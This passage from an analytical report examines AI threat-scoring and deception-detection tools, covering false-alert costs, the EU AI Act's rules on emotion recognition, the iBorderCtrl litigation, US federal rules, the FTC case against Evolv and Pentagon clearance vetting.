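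Some threats involve nothing that a search could find. A pilot who intends to crash an aircraft carries no forbidden object, so searching his bag after an alert will clear him. If the follow-up check can't distinguish him from a harmless pilot, the alert is useless, however good the software is. An agency should write down what the follow-up check would look for before it estimates any benefit.

Sellers often present savings as a benefit in their own right. Clearspeed advertises a 95% cut in vetting time, a 65% cut in spending on investigations and an accuracy above 97%, and attributes all three figures to US Special Operations Command. Clearing two-thirds of candidates at random would save about as much, so the savings are worth having only if the software clears few hostile candidates. The agency would also have to compare the software with other uses of the money, such as more random checks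 or trained interviewers.

### From a second look to a lost clearance

So far, each false alert has taken ten minutes. The next table uses the same reported rates and the same base rate of 1 in 100,000, and changes only what happens after an alert. The costs are invented round numbers that a buyer should replace with their own.

| Action after an alert | Cost of a false alert | What one hit must be worth | Reasonable position |
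|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute second look | $20 | $89,000 | Use, if the field trial shows a clear lead |
| Missed flight | $500 | $2.2 million | Restrict: rebook and compensate |
| Refused visa | $10,000 | $44 million | Refuse as a ground for the decision |
| Lost security clearance | $200,000 | $890 million | Refuse as a ground for the decision |
| Lethal force | $10 million | $44 billion | Refuse |

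Whether the action taken on an alert produces new evidence matters more than the money involved. A bag search can show within minutes that an alert was wrong. Refusing a visa ends the inquiry, so nobody learns whether the applicant was harmless, and the agency may count the refusal as a success. The applicant also has little basis for an appeal, because no document can prove that a pause was innocent.

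Polygraph screening shows how a weak signal can end someone's career. An opinion article in Defense One (2025) describes agencies that halted clearances after an examiner noted strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, although nobody ever documented disqualifying behaviour. Officially the results were not conclusive, but in practice agencies often used them to filter applicants. When examiners suggested an anomaly, some applicants volunteered minor matters that changed how others saw them. Supporters can fairly say that such admissions are sometimes important, but they come from the questioning, and a fake machine could also prompt them.

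An agency that allows the score to prompt a second look therefore needs rules against using it for anything else. Officers could see only the instruction to check someone, with no number or colour. The score could expire when the check ends and not be shared with other agencies. Without such limits, nearly every pilot screened monthly would end up with an alert on file.

### When there is no time for a second check

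In a raid or an armed stop, an officer may have a second or two between the alert and the decision to shoot, so the alert itself has to be reliable enough to justify force. If shooting a harmless person is as bad as failing to stop an attacker, at least half of the alerts must be right. With TruthAI's likelihood ratio of 22.5, about 1 in 23 of the people scored would have to be attackers. If shooting a harmless person is nine times as bad, 90% of the alerts must be right, and about 29% of the people scored would have to be attackers.

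Police sometimes face groups in which attackers are that common. But they then already have a reason to think so, such as a witness's call or a visible gun, and the software adds less.

A low score can also put officers at risk if they relax after seeing it. If one person in ten is an attacker and the software clears 10% of attackers and 96% of harmless people, about 1 in 87 of those it clears is an attacker. Officers can also become more confident in a message as they pass it on, as happened in the Kenwood High School case.

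Good results from a checkpoint would not carry over to a moving camera, so it is sensible to refuse live tactical use if there has been no independent field test on tactical video. A police force could still score recordings afterwards for training, where an instructor has time to disagree with the result.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers most threat scores, through several provisions. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions from people's biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Commission guidance from that month limits "safety" to protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. A warehouse therefore could not score the emotion in its workers' voices to find thieves. A school that wanted an aggression detector like the one ProPublica tested would have to rely on the safety exception, and that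 detector's false alarms would make this hard to defend.

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. Its definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring intentions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of body-worn cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" from gait, movement and the face to judge whether somebody is likely to fight. Another example is a system that monitors the mood of a concert crowd and sends guards where it turns aggressive. A system that detects anger stays in this category even if its seller calls the anger an "attitude".

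Detecting an obvious movement or a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion, so software that only reports a punch probably does not count. A detector of raised arms might not count either, but it could if the operator labels its alerts "acts of aggression", as TfL did in London.

The European Union's (2024) list of high-risk uses includes polygraphs "or similar tools" that public authorities use in migration and border control, and systems that assess the security risk a traveller poses. A separate entry covers polygraph-like tools in law enforcement. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts voice stress analysis and software that interprets body language or speech cues as similar tools. A program that transcribes police interviews and marks changes of tone without assessing truthfulness falls outside the polygraph entry, but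 it may still count as emotion recognition.

The Commission also rejects the argument that having a human make the final decision changes a system's classification. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

The Act's high-risk entries for polygraphs cover only uses that other EU or national law allows, so a border agency needs a separate legal basis. The Act also bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Under the draft guidelines, this ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, but a checkpoint that scores every traveller has no such facts about most of them. Whether a score from voice or posture counts as profiling in this sense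 will depend on the system, so an agency should get a legal opinion before the shadow-mode stage.

The dates changed in 2026. The Commission had proposed amendments in 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The dates that matter here are:

| Rule | Date |
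|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use, with an exception for lawful crime detection | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for the high-risk uses described here | From 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. That standard covers providers' quality management.

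The requirements for high-risk systems apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private stadium could install a crowd-mood system before December 2027 and, if it kept the system unchanged, never have to meet the requirements. An agency that wants the protection sooner can write the requirements into its contract, including the duty to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

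### The court case over iBorderCtrl

Outsiders got little help from the law in checking iBorderCtrl. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German politician and later a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency that managed the project's funding for documents on the project, including those on ethics, legality and results. The agency withheld much of the material to protect the commercial interests of the consortium that built the system.

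In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour. It found that the agency should have considered releasing the parts of the documents that did not concern the product itself, such as general assessments of the ethics and law of automated lie detection. But the agency could withhold information about the consortium's own tools and methods. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

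The courts' concern was reasonable, since companies might avoid publicly funded research if competitors could request their work. The courts also considered that the project's duty to publish results served the public interest. But what a consortium chooses to publish may not include the data a buyer needs to recalculate an error rate. The agency can best secure that data before signing, through a contract that gives it the raw counts, the excluded cases and the right to show them to independent reviewers.

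### The United States' rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. For federal agencies, the Office of Management and Budget set rules in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum practices for such systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that falls short unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

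If every alert leads to a search, an airport agency would find it hard to argue that the officer's role in the decision keeps the alert from being a principal basis for it. The memorandum also exempts national security systems and, under certain conditions, small pilots. The pilot exemption is sensible because it allows field trials, but SPOT shows that a trial without an end date can turn into a programme. A federal buyer should also check for later instructions from the White House.

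Private employers face an older and stricter law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which generally forbids them to use lie detectors on staff or applicants. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and "psychological stress evaluators", the type of device that Dektor introduced in the 1970s. The exceptions for security firms and theft investigations allow only polygraphs. Government employers are exempt, which is one reason the market for voice vetting leans towards the military and the police. The law protects workers, so it does not stop an insurer from analysing a customer's voice.

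Regulators can use consumer-protection law against exaggerated accuracy claims. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-powered scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums, of misleading customers about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. According to the complaint, the scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student used in a stabbing there in 2022. After the school raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products' ability to detect weapons and gave certain schools the option to cancel their contracts.

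The FTC's case against Evolv was easier than one about threat scores would be, because Evolv's scanners look for objects. A tester can carry a knife through a scanner, but the FTC would first have to establish what an accuracy claim about "risk" means. In either case, the law requires a seller to have evidence for a claim before making it. The FTC acted years after some schools had signed contracts. Sternstein reports that hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs continued to award contracts for weapon scanners that the FTC and security specialists say do not perform as advertised. A buyer can protect itself better by making the advertised error rates a condition of the contract, with a right to cancel if its own tests contradict them.

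### The Pentagon's polygraph slides

A false alert does some of its worst harm in security clearance vetting, and in 2026 the Pentagon appeared to be moving towards using AI deception analysis there. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the government's background checks and has enrolled millions of clearance holders in continuous vetting, according to Defense One (2026). The declassified slides that Sternstein reported on covered text, voices and faces, and included models meant to detect "deceptive speech" patterns. In July an unnamed Pentagon official defended such analysis as standardised and objective, and said it would help human investigators, not replace them.

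National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors objected that reading minds from speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions had no scientific backing, would compound errors, and might violate civil liberties in a field where applicants have few rights. The objection about errors is strongest if the software and the polygraph both respond to fear, because both would then misjudge the same nervous but honest applicants. The official's point about standardisation is correct but incomplete, because applying one rule to everybody can also mean making the same mistake about everyone who speaks the same way.

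DCSA answered on 30 September, and Sternstein published the reply on 5 October. The agency said that active research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" project included no generative AI, large language models, facial action coding, micro-expression analysis or vocal analysis. This contrasts with the slides, the July statements and documents for the 2027 budget, but the reply covers only that project and does not address the other models for finding deceptive patterns in spoken and written language.

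Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* describes tests of EyeDetect, a commercial system that gives people a credibility score based on their pupils and eye movements as they answer questions on a screen. By 2022, live testing at the Defense Intelligence Agency had produced mixed results. The Pentagon then commissioned its own scoring algorithm, and Congress added $3 million in fiscal 2023. According to Aftergood's summary, a 2008 report by the JASON scientists listed eye tracking among the techniques that were unproven for detecting deception. DCSA says that it tests new technologies rigorously and will give decision-makers the results.

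According to Biometric Update, as of 2025 neither of the two government directives on what clearance holders must report and how officials judge their eligibility authorised the use of eye-movement or other biometric credibility scores as evidence. The government issued a separate directive when it wanted to use social media in clearance decisions. A directive on threat scores would have to define acceptable evidence, error rates and appeals. Until one exists, there are no rules for how much weight an investigator should give a score or how an applicant can contest it.
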